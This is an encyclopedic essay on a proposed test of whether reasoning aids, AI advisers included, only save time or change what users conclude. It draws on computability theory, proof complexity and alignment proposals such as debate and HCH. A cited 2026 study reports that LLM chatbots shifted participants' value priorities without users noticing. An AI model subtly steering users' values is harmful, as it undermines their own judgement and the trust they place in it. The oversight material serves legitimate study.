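# The "would eventually have reached it unaided" test for neutral reasoning aids

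## What the test says and what it is for

Under one proposed counterfactual test, a reasoning aid is neutral if its user, given enough time alone, would have reached the same answer. The test is meant to separate help that only saves time from help that changes what a person ends up believing, whether it comes from calculators, reference books, colleagues or, increasingly, AI systems. The test has no single author. Its parts come from computability theory, the philosophy of idealised judgement and writing on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want them to. It matters most where the user cannot follow how the aid works and has no independent way to check its answer.

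Number theory supplies a simple case. In October 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole presented to the American Mathematical Society the two prime factors of a number that Marin Mersenne had listed as prime in 1644:

2^67 − 1 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

Édouard Lucas had shown in 1876 that Mersenne was wrong to call 2^67 − 1 prime, but he did not find a factor, according to *193707721*, an entry in PrimePages' online catalogue of primes. In *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*, Cole (1903) describes first searching the numbers up to sixteen million and finding no factor. Cole then wrote the number as a difference of two squares and used remainders to narrow the possible values for half the sum of the factors. One of the remaining series was 1,323,536,760x + 1,160,932,384, and x = 287 gave the correct value.

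Popular accounts say this work took "three years of Sundays". The historian Corry, in *Hunting Prime Numbers*, finds no source for the phrase except the mathematician E. T. Bell, who claimed to have heard it from Cole in 1911 and whose stories historians tend to distrust. The factors themselves are not in doubt, and a computer can now find them almost instantly. GNU's *factor*, a free command-line program, takes about 4 milliseconds on a chip from around 2021 to factor a number near 2^92, and Cole's number is smaller and has a smaller least factor. If Bell's figure is right, and a Sunday meant eight hours of work, the program is roughly a billion times faster than Cole was. With the program, Cole would have found the same two primes sooner.

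### Questions without an answer key

A counterfactual test isn't strictly necessary for Cole's number. Anyone can check the factors with one long multiplication, whatever produced them, so a user who has never seen the program's code can rely on its output as safely as the programmer can.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, extend this kind of checking to people who use large language models (LLMs). In one example, an LLM claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser picks one of the schedule's J requirements at random and checks it. If the schedule has a conflict, each check exposes it with probability at least 1/J, so enough passed checks justify accepting the claim. The organiser can do this without learning anything about how the model works. But the method depends on Zhang and colleagues' explicit assumption that each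 statement under review is true or false regardless of what the reviewer thinks.

They contrast their setting with formal work on AI oversight that treats human judgements as determining what is correct. For example, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) discusses an AI system that drafts a law or a contract. Whether a passage does its job depends on how people interpret it, in the worst case a judge in court. Questions about what a person values, or which of two lives would suit them better, arguably depend on human judgement in the same way. Someone who asks an AI adviser such a question cannot check the reply against an independent fact. The best available standard is the person's own considered judgement, and reaching it takes time they were hoping to save.

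The test compares the advice with what the person would have come to think without it. It is attractive because it refers only to the reasoner, so it requires no theory of the good life and works in principle even if the adviser's workings are entirely hidden.

Such a comparison is worth making because reasoning aids can influence people even without recommending anything. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) proposed research on AI systems that help people deliberate, and warned that relying on them leaves people open to accidental or intentional manipulation. In the experiment behind *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), three LLMs discussed dilemmas with participants and left the decision to them. The participants' value priorities still shifted temporarily, on average toward a more personal focus. Their favourable ratings of the conversations did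 not reflect the shift, so user satisfaction is poor evidence that an aid has had no influence. The experiment does not yet show that the chatbots fail the counterfactual test, since people who think through a dilemma alone may shift too.

That finding also bears on the main alternative, which is to ask how the person relates to the new view. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with LLMs, counts a change of moral position as genuine learning if the user reflects on the AI's perspective, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the result represents their own values. A researcher can look for those signs in a transcript, but can't see there what the user would have concluded unaided. However, the criterion relies on the user's own feeling that the new view represents their values, and they may still feel this when a gentle and agreeable influence has changed their mind.

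### The test in words and symbols

In this report, the *reasoner* is the person, group or AI system whose own judgement people are relying on. An *aid* is anything outside the reasoner that supplies answers or steps, and it is *opaque* if the reasoner cannot follow or check its workings while using it. The *unaided run* is the imagined deliberation in which the reasoner works on the same question without the aid.

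An aid is *neutral*, then, if it changes how fast the reasoner reaches a conclusion but not which conclusion the reasoner reaches. To put this in symbols, let R(Q, t) be the answer that the reasoner holds on question Q after working unaided for time t, and let R_A(Q) be the answer the reasoner reaches with aid A. The aid is neutral on Q if there is some time T such that

R(Q, t) = R_A(Q) for every t ≥ T.

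In other words, the unaided answer eventually stops changing, and the final answer is the one the aid led to.

An unaided run *halts* if the reasoner stops deliberating and announces a final answer, as Cole did. It *settles* if the answer never changes after some point, whether or not the reasoner knows this. For example, someone searching for a counterexample to a true claim about all whole numbers may believe the claim from the first day and never change their mind, but the search can never be completed, so the run settles without halting. The formula requires only that the run settle. The answer on which a run halts or settles is its *endpoint*.

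The test does not depend on whether the conclusion is true. If Cole were prone to an arithmetical error that he would never catch, a program with the same error would count as neutral for him and a correct program would not. Neutrality also depends on the question and the reasoner, so an adviser may be neutral on a tax calculation but not on whether to have children.

The formula sets no limit on T, the time allowed. In 1932 Derrick Henry Lehmer built a photoelectric machine that tried ten million candidates in a few minutes while factoring a large number. According to Corry, Lehmer reckoned that a man would need three hundred years for the same work, "if he did not get stale". But a man who could work for three hundred years without dying or going stale would not be quite the same reasoner as the man who started. Someone has to decide which version of the reasoner R describes, and whether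 that version may use a pencil, a library or a friend.

R depends only on the question and the time, so the formula leaves out the order in which considerations come up. A reasoner might consider the same arguments in a different order in two unaided runs and reach different conclusions. Some questions may have more than one stable endpoint, and then the formula does not determine which one the aid has to match. The formula also provides no way to find R(Q, t) for large t. The aid is useful because it spares the reasoner the unaided run, so nobody has observed that run in the cases that matter most.

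The equals sign also needs interpreting, because it isn't always clear when two answers count as the same. Two pairs of prime factors are easy to compare, but two pieces of career advice may recommend the same job for opposite reasons, and two drafts of a contract may differ by one comma. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite cases in which a misplaced comma cost companies and governments millions of dollars.

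### Where the idea appears

Writers on AI alignment usually assume this test but seldom state it as a doctrine. They do state half of it, which defines the right answer as the one that long or improved deliberation would produce. They tend not to state the other half, which is that a good aid delivers the same answer sooner.

An early version of the test appears in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004), which proposes having a powerful AI act on what humanity would want under better conditions, one of which is that people "thought faster". Yudkowsky's example is someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who after an extra week of thought would see, and prefer, a way that takes three ropes and a teddy bear. This is the unaided run with t set at one week. Yudkowsky then extends the phrase to cover thinking smarter, with more computing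 power or more neurons, which makes the comparison one with a different reasoner rather than the same reasoner later. The other conditions, such as knowing more and being more the people we wish to be, are even further from a test of time alone.

Yudkowsky also anticipated some of these problems. The essay uses "spread" for how unpredictable the extrapolated wish becomes, "muddle" for how much it contradicts itself, and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are today. For one human helping a friend, Yudkowsky recommends staying within what the friend would readily agree to after hearing the explanation. That rule is far more cautious than the counterfactual test, which would let an aid jump straight to a conclusion that baffles its user, provided the user would eventually have reached it unaided.

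Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, tried to make the long deliberation precise. His *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) specifies an AI's goal indirectly, through what a simulated human would write down after deliberating for a very long time. It was the first precise specification he knew of that he did not find obviously terrible, but he did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

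A later post by Christiano, *Implementing our considered judgment*, replaces the very long time with a few days and an oracle. A person receives a question and may reason, write programs, run experiments and talk to friends. The person may also put any further question to the oracle, which replies with the person's own considered judgement on it, meaning whatever the same few-day process would have produced for that further question. If J is the oracle and R[J] is the set of answers the person would give with J at hand (Christiano's R takes an oracle where the R above takes a time), then J represents the person's considered judgement when

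J = R[J].

Another few days of reflection would then change none of the answers. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists if the answers are allowed to be random, though there may be several. The oracle lets short stretches of work add up to a very long one. For example, when the person faces a huge computation, they can do one step and ask J for the result of the rest.

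This baseline includes software and friends, so it is not unaided in the everyday sense. Christiano doubted that it would work for every reasoner. He thought a four-year-old's considered judgement about political economy would probably be no better than the child's first reaction. The hope is that adults have crossed some threshold that the child has not, for instance because they know to ask how they should approach a question.

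Christiano gave the scheme a simpler form in *Humans Consulting HCH* in January 2016 (republished as paulfchristiano, 2018). A man called Hugh consults a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Christiano called this the best available way to specify "a human's enlightened judgment". Richard Kennaway objected in the comments that even a machine that simulated Hugh at high speed would give only "the same answer that unaided Hugh would have got, but faster". His description very nearly defines a neutral aid, but he offered it as a reason to doubt that the machine would be much use to anyone.

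Others in these discussions use a simpler stand-in. They define what a single human wants as whatever that human would decide after deliberating for as long as they like. AI helpers should then produce within seconds the same decision that would have taken the human ages.

The most developed technical idea related to this one is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) model the judge as a fast algorithm and ask what it can decide with the debaters' help. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below some n-bit number. An unaided judge could find the count by testing every candidate, which would take up to 2^n tests. In the debate, one side states the total and the subtotal for each half of the range, and the other side points to a half where the count is false. They repeat this with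 the disputed half until they disagree about a single number, which the judge then tests.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the approach to procedures that consult human judgement. They prove that, under suitable assumptions, a fixed number of human judgements is enough to check the outcome, however many steps the procedure takes. A little human effort can therefore verify what would otherwise require extremely long reflection. The guarantee covers procedures that someone could spell out step by step and that finish within a known time. A person's reflection on their own values may not meet either condition. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which builds on this line of work, adds the requirement that small variations in the input probabilities must not sway "the computation accelerated by debate". If such small differences would change the outcome of a person's long deliberation,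 there may be no single conclusion for debate to help them reach sooner.

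## Calculations and proofs, where the test works best

Most of the questions that the test's wording leaves open don't arise in arithmetic. Every way of working out a sum finishes and gives the same number, so unaided reasoning can reach only one answer, and an aid's answer either matches it or doesn't. Much the same is true of proofs, except those too long for anyone ever to have written out.

### Why the order of the steps makes no difference

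Mathematicians describe calculations with rewriting systems. A rewriting system consists of expressions and rules for replacing one expression with another, and a calculation is a chain of replacements that stops when no rule applies any more. With the usual rules for adding and multiplying whole numbers, someone who simplifies (2+3)×(4+1) from the left writes

(2+3)×(4+1) → 5×(4+1) → 5×5 → 25,

and someone who starts from the right writes

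(2+3)×(4+1) → (2+3)×5 → 5×5 → 25.

The two calculations part at the first step and meet again at 5×5.

A process is *confluent* if further steps can always bring two routes from one starting point back together, however long the routes are. Testing this directly is laborious because it means comparing whole routes. In 1942 the British mathematician Max Newman proved that comparing single steps is enough, provided that the process always ends. Newman's lemma has two conditions:

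1. Every route ends, so no chain of steps goes on for ever.
2. Whenever an expression allows two different single steps, further steps lead from both outcomes to some common expression.

If both conditions hold, every route from a given starting point ends at the same result.

Suppose, for contradiction, that some expression has two different results. If an expression one step further on also has two results, we move to it and repeat. Since no route goes on forever, this must stop at an expression x that has two results, while every expression one step beyond x has only one. Let the routes to x's two results begin with steps to y and z. By the second condition, y and z both lead to some common expression w. The result w leads to is therefore the only result of both y and z, so x's two results are the same, which contradicts the assumption that they differ.

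Simplifying sums and products meets both conditions. Each step in the example removes one plus or times sign, so an expression with three signs takes exactly three steps. Two steps in different parts of the expression give the same result in either order.

The lemma fails without the first condition. Suppose a juror can switch indefinitely between leaning towards "guilty" and leaning towards "not guilty", and from either leaning can cast the matching vote, which is final. A juror who leans towards "guilty" can vote that way at once or switch leanings first. These two steps can rejoin, because a juror who has switched can switch back and cast the same vote. The same holds for the other leaning. Yet the juror may end on either verdict, and the two verdicts cannot rejoin because votes are final.

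Alonzo Church and J. Barkley Rosser had proved a related theorem in 1936 for the lambda calculus, a notation that can express any computation. They showed that it is confluent, so a calculation has at most one final result, though some calculations never end.

Confluence means that, in the counterfactual test, R can depend only on the question and the time. The order in which someone simplifies an expression may affect how long the work takes, but not the result. The aid can also use a different method from its user's. A pocket calculator handles numbers in binary, which few of its users could follow, but it is neutral as long as it displays the number that their own methods would have produced.

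### Slips

People don't always apply their own rules correctly. In 1873 William Shanks, an English amateur mathematician, published π to 707 decimal places, calculated by hand. Only the first 527 are correct. Shanks died in 1882, and nobody found the error until 1944, when D. F. Ferguson recalculated π with a mechanical desk calculator.

Taken literally, the test would count Ferguson's calculator as an influence that changes people's conclusions. Shanks, working unaided, got the 528th digit of pi wrong and never revised it, and the calculator gave a different answer.

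The test therefore has to refer to a reasoner free of *slips*, which are errors the reasoner would recognise as such by their own rules. Shanks's later digits did not follow from the formula he had chosen for π, and he would presumably have accepted a correction from anyone who showed him the faulty line. If R stands for Shanks without slips, the machine that corrected him is neutral. The same change reverses the verdict on an imaginary Cole who makes an arithmetical error he would never catch. The correct program is now the neutral one, as long as the error breaks Cole's own rules.

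This repair depends on knowing the reasoner's rules separately from what the reasoner does. Anyone can look up the rules of arithmetic, but someone choosing between two careers has no such rules to consult, so it may be impossible to tell whether a change of mind is a slip or a new opinion.

Repetition removes some slips even when nobody can point to the faulty line. Suppose a reasoner gets a calculation wrong one time in ten and the errors are independent of one another. If the reasoner does the calculation five times and takes the majority answer, that answer is right whenever at least three runs are right, which has probability

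0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² ≈ 0.991.

Eleven runs raise the figure to about 99.97%.

Long calculations need to be repeated step by step. Someone who errs on one step in a thousand will complete a ten-thousand-step calculation without a mistake only about once in 22,000 runs, so repeating the whole calculation and taking the majority answer is useless. Doing each step three times and keeping the majority result cuts the error rate to about three in a million per step, and the whole calculation then comes out right about 97% of the time.

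Repeating a calculation the same way, however many times, does not correct a systematic error. A student who believes that (a+b)² equals a² + b² will work out (2+3)² as 4 + 9 = 13 on all five attempts. If the same student added first, they would get 5² = 25. Both routes finish but give different numbers, so the student's rules are not confluent, and the unaided answer depends on which route the student takes. A student who tries both will notice the conflict and probably drop the false rule.

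A check by a different method is therefore worth more than another run of the same one. Shanks had used the formula

π/4 = 4 arctan(1/5) − arctan(1/239),

whereas Ferguson used

π/4 = 3 arctan(1/4) + arctan(1/20) + arctan(1/1985).

Shanks's intermediate figures played no part in Ferguson's calculation, so the old mistake could not carry over.

### How long is "eventually"?

A reasoner who never makes mistakes or gets tired can answer any question with a finite number of cases by checking them all, though the number may be very large. For example, there are 2^100 ways to assign a hundred people to a red team and a blue team. Checking one assignment a second would take about 1.3 × 10^30 seconds, roughly 3 trillion times the age of the universe. A machine a billion times faster would still need about 2,900 times the age of the universe.

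The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives a more practical example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). An employee of Meta has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. According to Fortnow, nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300. If the network has three billion users, the number of such groups has more than 2,200 digits. But if an aid supplies a list of 300 names, the employee can verify it by checking all 44,850 pairs, which takes about twelve and a half hours at one pair a second.

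The formula requires only that the unaided answer match after some time T. If T can be any finite number, the aid only saves the employee time, because a complete search would eventually find a suitable group. (If there are several, any of them will do.) But then the test adds nothing to a test of accuracy. When a question has finitely many cases, a reasoner who makes no mistakes and has unlimited time always reaches a right answer, so an aid is "neutral" exactly when its answer is correct.

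If T has to be physically possible, the employee's unaided run would have produced no answer, so the aid fails the test even though it misled no one. The unlimited reading is good enough for detecting distortion, since it catches any aid that gives a wrong answer. But the claim that an aid merely saves time requires the physical reading, because an aid can't save someone trillions of years that they were never going to have.

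One computer proof falls between these extremes. A Pythagorean triple is a set of three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, with a² + b² = c². The mathematician Ronald Graham had offered $100 for an answer to whether all the whole numbers from 1 upwards can be divided into two groups so that neither contains a complete triple. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that they cannot. Such a division is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for those from 1 to 7,825.

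There are 2^7825 ways to divide the numbers up to 7,825 into two groups, so no computer could try them one at a time. The team used a SAT solver, a program that determines whether any set of yes-or-no choices satisfies a list of constraints. It can rule out enormous numbers of cases at once. For example, once 3 and 4 are in the same group, 5 must go in the other, and each forced choice may force more. The team split the problem into a million parts and then split each part again. The computation took about two days on 800 processor cores, or 35,000 hours of processor time. With the solver's standard settings, it would have taken roughly 300,000 hours.

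The resulting proof fills almost 200 terabytes. At one byte a second, it would take more than six million years to read, so no person could finish it. Heule and colleagues describe proofs of this type as, from a human point of view, "a giant heap of random information".

The last step is easy to follow, however. In every successful division of the numbers up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 are in one group, and 625 and 7,800 are in the other. Since

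5,180² + 5,865² = 625² + 7,800² = 7,825²,

there is nowhere to put 7,825. What nobody can survey is the computation showing that every successful division has this form.

On the unlimited reading, the solver is neutral because a person could in principle apply the same rules to the same cases. On the physical reading, the verdict depends on whether a proof that people can read exists, which Heule and colleagues left open. If one does, a mathematician might have found it within a career, and the solver produced the answer sooner. If the vast division into cases is the best possible proof, no unaided person would ever have known the answer.

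### Boolos's curious inference

How long a proof has to be depends partly on which principles it may use. The standard demonstration is an argument that the American logician George Boolos published in 1987. It concerns a rapidly growing function f, which these three rules define:

- f(m, 1) = 2
- f(1, n+1) = f(1, n) + 2
- f(m+1, n+1) = f(m, f(m+1, n))

Two further premises are that the number 1 has some property D and that whenever a number has D, so does the next. The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has D.

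The conclusion plainly follows. One can start from 1 and apply the last premise repeatedly until one reaches f(5, 5). But f grows extremely fast. The values of f(1, n) are 2, 4, 6 and so on, and those of f(2, n) are the powers of 2. The value of f(3, 4) is already 65,536, and f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos, each the exponent of the one below. f(5, 5) is far larger still. First-order logic, the usual logic of "all" and "some", can generalise about things but not about properties. In *A curious inference*, Boolos (1987) showed that in a standard system of first-order logic without lemmas, the shortest proof has a number of steps comparable to f(5, 5). Nobody could write such a proof down, because the universe contains too few atoms.

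Allowing lemmas would not help, according to *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026), because the lemma that one would need generalises over properties. Second-order logic permits this. It includes a principle called comprehension, under which any condition that one can write down defines a property. With comprehension, the proof fits on a page or so:

1. Call a property *inductive* if 1 has it and it always passes from a number to the next. By the premises, D is inductive.
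2. Call a number *regular* if it has every inductive property. The numbers 1 to 5 are regular.
3. Treat "f(1, n) is regular" as a property of n. It is inductive, because f(1, 1) is 2 and each later value is two steps above the one before.
4. If "f(m, n) is regular" is an inductive property of n, then so is "f(m+1, n) is regular". This follows from the third rule for f.
5. Four uses of step 4 lead from f(1, n) to f(5, n). Since 5 is regular, so is f(5, 5), and it therefore has every inductive property, including D.

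In *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (2022), Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues tried the problem on programs that search for proofs in higher-order logic, which also allows generalisation over properties. The programs could not solve it unassisted. When the researchers supplied definitions of "inductive" and of the property in steps 3 and 4, several programs found the lemmas without further help. With a single combined definition, one line of notation, one program found a proof in a few milliseconds.

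Suppose a reasoner uses only first-order rules and an aid reports that f(5, 5) has D. The aid passes, because the reasoner would reach the same conclusion given unlimited time. More generally, in pure logic, any first-order conclusion that the second-order principles yield from first-order premises also has a first-order proof, however long. An aid that uses comprehension in this way therefore never leads the reasoner to a conclusion that the reasoner's own rules would not support.

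The guarantee does not extend to every stronger principle. Adding second-order principles to a formal theory of arithmetic, and letting its rule of induction apply to the new properties, shortens proofs but also settles some statements that the original theory can neither prove nor refute, such as the statement that the original theory contains no contradiction. A reasoner who kept to the old rules would never settle such a statement, so an aid that settles it has not saved the reasoner time.

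On the physical reading, the answer depends on whether the reasoner would have thought of the right definition. Boolos did, without a theorem-proving program, but another logician might have spent a lifetime applying the step from n to n+1. People invent concepts while they think, so it would be artificial to limit the unaided run to the rules it started with. But if the run can include new concepts, its length depends on when the reasoner would have thought of them, and nobody can calculate that.

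### Would have found it, or can check it

Proofs found by AI systems raise the same problem on a larger scale. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979.

The conjecture is about two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with 30 rows and 30 columns, each formula has about 2.7 × 10^32 terms. A method familiar from school algebra finds the determinant in roughly 9,000 multiplications, because the minus signs allow shortcuts. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that, by Anthropic's proof, the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of an n×n table must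 grow at least as fast as 2 to the power of a constant times (log n)^(4/3), which eventually exceeds every fixed power of n.

Anthropic's proof consists of a 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of code for Lean, a program that checks each step of a formal proof. OpenAI's proof followed less than four hours later with about 440,000 lines, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026).

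Mathematicians had been looking for a proof for 47 years, and it is unclear whether they would eventually have found one. The Cambridge researcher Tom Gur told *New Scientist* that the advance went far beyond the techniques they had, according to 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*. But the ingredients were not new. Fortnow describes a split into two cases, one solved by an argument about the rank of a matrix and the other by diagonalisation, a method Fortnow had surveyed in 2000. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls diagonalisation "the oldest trick in the book" and finds the two companies' techniques similar. This similarity is only weak evidence that the idea was within people's reach, since both AI systems had presumably learned from much the same literature.

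Unlimited time again makes the question too easy. A tireless reasoner could write out every possible text in order of length and test whether each one is a valid proof. Since a proof exists, the search would end. By that standard, anyone would eventually have found every provable theorem, even though a 32-letter alphabet allows 2^500 texts of only 100 characters.

A different project gives much better grounds for saying that an AI system only saved time. Anthropic's models translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. Mathematicians already had the proof, and some were working from a detailed plan to translate it, a job that Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes as expected to take years.

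The VP ≠ VNP case also shows that comparing only conclusions may be a mistake. Someone who had believed Valiant's conjecture since 1979 gave the same answer before and after the proof, so under the formula the proof was neutral for them from the first day, even though it gave them a certainty they had lacked. The test can detect that change only if people are asked for their degree of confidence or for a proof. For example, Aaronson reports that the news about VP and VNP raised his confidence that P ≠ NP, a harder problem, from 95% to 96%.

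People can check the result despite this uncertainty about what they would have found. Lean applies the same fixed rules to every line, and Aaronson writes that such certificates establish correctness well beyond what journals normally demand. A mathematician can therefore rely on the theorem without a view on whether humans would have proved it by 2050, or ever.

Checking still leaves the user some work. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, explains that a reader must first compare the statement in the code with the theorem in the paper. Its example is a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept the statement as well formed, though it would reject any attempted proof. The reader must also run the code. The blogger ran out of memory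 on the 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem and had to borrow a machine with 96 cores.

A check can also take a lot of computing. In the Pythagorean triples problem, anyone can confirm a successful way of dividing the numbers up to 7,824 in about a second. Confirming that no way of dividing them works up to 7,825 took about 16,000 hours of processor time, almost half of what it took to find the proof.

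A reader can check every step of a proof and still miss the idea behind it. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours on a manuscript by Johan Håstad as a graduate student in 1985, until he felt he had verified every step. When his adviser then asked him for the intuition, he could not give any.

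## Deliberation that never settles

If a statement has no proof, a search for one through every possible text goes on forever, and the reasoner can never tell this from the search alone. In general, an unaided run may halt, settle on an answer without the reasoner knowing it has settled, or keep changing its answer forever.

### Right from the start but never sure

In the seventeenth century Pierre de Fermat claimed that two nth powers of positive whole numbers never add up to another nth power if n is greater than 2. In 1769 Leonhard Euler made a similar conjecture, which implies that four fifth powers never add up to a fifth power. For each claim, a program could try one combination of numbers after another and stop if it finds a counterexample. Someone watches one of the programs and has to say whether it will ever stop. A simple policy is to answer "no" while it is running and "yes" once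 it has stopped.

Euler's program does stop, because

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵,

as L. J. Lander and T. R. Parkin discovered with a computer in 1966. The watcher switches from "no" to "yes" and never switches back. Fermat's program never stops, because his claim is true, so there the watcher's "no" is right from the first minute. The policy leads to the truth in both cases, with at most one change of mind. But until Euler's program stops, the watcher has no way to tell which case they are in.

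Two papers in the March 1965 issue of *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* turned this idea into a theory. In *Limiting recursion*, Gold (1965) considered procedures that produce an endless series of guesses. Such a procedure solves a problem "in the limit" if, from some point on, every guess is the same correct answer. In *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, Putnam (1965) described a machine that prints "yes" or "no" and may change its answer any finite number of times, provided the last answer is correct. Putnam noted that even when the machine has reached the right answer, "we are never sure that we have the correct answer".

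Putnam also considered procedures with a fixed limit on the number of changes. The watcher needs only one. Someone deciding whether exactly one of two programs stops needs two. They begin with "no", switch to "yes" when one program stops, and return to "no" if the other also stops. Putnam proved that a fixed limit is possible only for questions built from ones like "does this program stop?" using "and", "or" and "not". A reasoner who has used up every permitted change knows that the current answer is final, so the watcher can be certain of a "yes" but not of a "no".

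Suppose an aid immediately answers "no" for Fermat's program. It passes the counterfactual test, because the watcher's unaided answer is "no" at every moment. Yet no stage of the unaided run could confirm that answer. If the aid also answers "no" for Euler's program, it fails the test. But if that program takes a century to stop, the aid and the watcher will agree until then, and nobody will be able to see the failure.

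Mathematicians can sometimes use proof instead of watching. Andrew Wiles completed a proof of Fermat's claim in 1994, which made the "no" certain. But Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no single procedure can determine, for every program, whether it stops. Whatever reliable rules of proof a reasoner adopts, there will be programs that run forever but that the reasoner can't prove will do so, and can only keep watching.

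### What waiting can show

The three kinds of run correspond to claims with different logical forms:

| Claim about the unaided run | What it means | What a finite wait can show |
|---|---|---|
| It halts with answer a | There is a time t at which the reasoner announces a as final | Confirms the claim if it is true |
| It settles on a | There is an N such that R(Q, t) = a for every t ≥ N | Neither confirms nor refutes the claim |
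| It never settles | For every N, the answer changes at some time after N | Neither confirms nor refutes the claim |

Someone may change an answer they have given for a century, then return to it the next day and keep it for good. Their answers so far therefore cannot show whether they will settle on it. That requires further knowledge, such as knowing that the reasoner has halted or has no permitted changes left.

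The formula for neutrality has the same form as "it settles on a", with the aided answer in place of a. Even if an experimenter could put a perfect copy of the user in a room without the aid and wait as long as they liked, they could report only whether the copy's answer agreed with the aided answer so far, unless the copy halted.

A harder question is whether a program will print infinitely many lines. For any reasoner who follows rules that a computer could carry out, we can write a program that simulates the reasoner considering this question about the program itself. The program prints a new line whenever the reasoner's current answer is "only finitely many". If the reasoner settles on that answer, the program prints forever, so the answer is wrong. If the reasoner settles on "infinitely many", the printing stops, so that answer is wrong too. The reasoner therefore either settles on a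 wrong answer or never settles.

Putnam's main theorem is that trial and error can always answer a yes-or-no question correctly exactly when a "yes" can be written both as "there is an a such that, for every b, ..." and as "for every a there is a b such that ...". In both, the dots stand for something a computer can check. A "yes" to the question about infinitely many lines has the second form, "for every number a there is a time b by which the program has printed a lines". In general, nobody can rewrite it in the first form.

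### Settling without a deadline

People often hold an opinion with some degree of confidence instead of answering "yes" or "no". *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and revises the probabilities daily, while a slower process proves theorems. The paper treats each probability as the price of a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits by trading at its prices while risking only a limited sum.

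This requirement forces the price of every statement to converge to a limit. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever, a trader could buy at the low price and sell at the high one, gaining at least 20 cents each time. The trader's profits would then grow without limit, which the definition rules out.

A price that expresses a degree of confidence can approach a limit without ever reaching it, as in 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on. The formula for neutrality requires exact equality, so it would treat this series as never settling. For degrees of confidence, the formula should instead require that, for any margin, however small, the two answers eventually stay less than that margin apart.

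Although the prices always converge, Garrabrant and colleagues proved that nobody can compute a deadline for them. Suppose there were a computable rule that gave, for each statement and margin, a day after which the price of a provable statement would always be within that margin of $1. One could then determine whether any given statement was provable by doing two things at once:

1. Search for a proof. If the statement is provable, the search will find one.
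2. Compare the price with $1 after each deadline. If the statement is not provable, its price approaches a limit below $1, so it eventually misses a deadline.

One of these must happen, so the method would always give an answer. But no method can determine, for every statement, whether it is provable in a theory strong enough to describe computer programs. So the supposed rule can't exist.

A logical inductor also responds differently from the watcher to a program that never stops. If the theory behind its proofs cannot establish that the program runs forever, the probability it assigns to the program stopping approaches a limit above zero. An aid that gives this probability as zero would then fail the test, and a tolerance would not help because the gap never closes. An aid that answers "no" to the watcher passes, even though the program is the same and both aids are correct. The results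 differ because the watcher has to give a definite answer, while the inductor may remain uncertain.

Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm shows that a reasoner can remain open to revision forever and still be certain to settle, though they call it impractical and it deals with logic rather than with what anyone should want. The requirement that no trader can exploit the algorithm makes it settle. But someone who wavers for years between two careers need not be exploitable in this way, even though they may lose time and sleep.

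### Arguments that keep each other going

Suppose someone wants to know when it is right to break a promise. They start with the rule that one must always keep promises. Then they imagine a case in which keeping a promise would lead to someone's death, and adopt the rule that one may break a promise whenever this does more good. Next they imagine secretly breaking a promise to a dying friend for a trivial gain. The new rule permits this, which seems so wrong to them that they return to the old one. If the case they considered last always seems more compelling, they will alternate between the two rules forever.

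Someone who notices the cycle will probably look for a third rule, for instance that one may break a promise only to prevent serious harm. But new cases may lead them to amend that rule, and then to amend the amendment, so their deliberation may never settle even if it never repeats itself.

Adjusting rules and judgements to each other in this way is called reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as testing parts of a system of beliefs against one another and revising them at all levels. The philosopher Daniel Bonevac argued in *Reflection Without Equilibrium* (2004) that such reflection need not reach an equilibrium. The process always stops in some formal models, but people need not revise their beliefs by a model's rules.

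The word "equilibrium" can be misleading here because it can refer to two states. The 2013 forum comment *A couple of quick points about “reflective equilibrium”* distinguishes a temporary state of coherence, which new considerations may disturb, from a stable state that someone reaches after considering every argument. The counterfactual test requires the stable state. A person whose views fit together today has an answer R(Q, t) for today's t but may not have reached an endpoint.

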